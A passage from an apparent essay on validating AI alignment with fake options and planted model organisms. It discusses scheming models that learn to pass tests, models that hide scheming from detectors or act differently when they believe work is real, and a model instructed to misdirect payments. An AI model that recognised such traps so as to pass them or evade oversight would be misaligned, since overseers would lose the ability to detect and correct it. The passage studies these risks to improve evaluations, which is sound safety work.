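- **Validating with the test.** The developer discards each model that fails and trains another by a different method. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

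The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training. MacDermott compares the two methods to looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase will probably find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract the first passer-by with a phone, who can look it up without speaking French.

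In Shlegeris's figures, 190 of the 270 models that his tests would block are schemers, or about 70%. If a developer trained one of these models until it passed, and the training only taught it to pass, it would still have about a 70% chance of being a schemer. If the developer instead discarded it and started again, a new model that passed would have a 1.4% chance of being one.

However, starting again is expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If alignment is hard, every method on the developer's list may fail, and the model that eventually passes may just be the best at passing. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance that a model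 is aligned to about 2%.

Validation can also gradually become training. Developers usually choose their next method by looking at what failed and changing it, so information about the fakes affects which models they build. Carlsmith accepts that using a detector for either validation or training can select for models that hide their scheming, but expects training to do so much more, and faster.

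Some people think developers should sometimes train on such tests instead of always keeping them in reserve. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to MacDermott that ordinary training already rewards many things that go along with good motives, and that some measures are more useful in training than in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a similar case, noting that current models seem fairly well aligned in some important ways. A developer could train on some fake options and save others for the final check. The saved options should differ from the trained ones in kind as well as detail, because a model that has learned to recognise stray credentials as a trap will probably recognise them in a different folder too.

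### Checking the method on models with known behaviour

To find out how often the method gives the right answer, testers need models whose true behaviour they already know. They can make some by deliberately training a flaw into a model, and researchers call the result a model organism. One team could train a tendency to misuse credentials into some models and leave others unchanged. A second team, not told which were which, could then try to identify the flawed models using fake options.

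The planted behaviour could be harmless. Testers might train a model to leave a certain comment in its code only when it believes its work is real, much like the earlier model that used type hints only in tests. They could then give it real work, count the comments, and compare the rate with the one they had predicted from their fakes. This would check the method against real use, which nobody can safely do with a takeover option.

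Such a check would need many models. To show with 95% confidence that the method catches at least 95% of schemers, as in Shlegeris's example, testers would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted schemers. To show with the same confidence that it blocks no more than 10% of harmless models, they would have to clear 29 out of 29. The models would also have to be independent examples. Testing 59 copies of one base model with the same planted flaw would be closer to running a single test.

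Uncertainty about what has been planted in the models is a bigger problem than the number of models. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any thought about what its owner believes, whereas a poker player who bluffs is trying to mislead an opponent. A model trained to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase is probably more like the dog, so catching it shows little about whether the same test would catch a model that deceives strategically.

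Researchers can try to plant a belief or a goal instead of a reflex, for example by training a model on invented documents. But they then have to check that the model really holds the belief, and Smith and colleagues point out that this requires the same uncertain methods used on any other model. Prompts raise a similar problem. When the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. This suggests that the prompt had changed what it believed, so labelling its answers as lies would probably have been wrong.

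The other sources of examples also have gaps. If researchers label a model deceptive only when its written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive, they will label it honest whenever it deceives without writing down the plan. Examples from real use are more natural, but there are usually even more possible explanations for the model's behaviour.

This shortage matters less when testers only want to know whether fakes predict the rate of a harmless habit, because they can count how often it occurs without deciding what the model intended. Testers do need reliable labels to claim that the method catches schemers or can tell a deliberate failure from a mistake.

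*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests practising on two models made to take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, to see whether investigators can tell which is which. In the paper's rough trial of this, researchers instructed a model to send money to an address one letter different from the correct one. For comparison, they took the record of a model that had paid the correct address and changed the spelling throughout, so that the model seemed to have paid the wrong address because it had been given that address. The researchers knew which case was which because they had created both, but following an instruction to misdirect money is different from wanting to misdirect it.

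Carlsmith notes that planted scheming may be shallower, and easier to remove, than scheming that arises naturally in training, so a method that catches every planted schemer could still miss a natural one. If the method misses planted schemers even though the fake options were supposed to be undetectable, it has a fault that its developers can look for before they rely on it.
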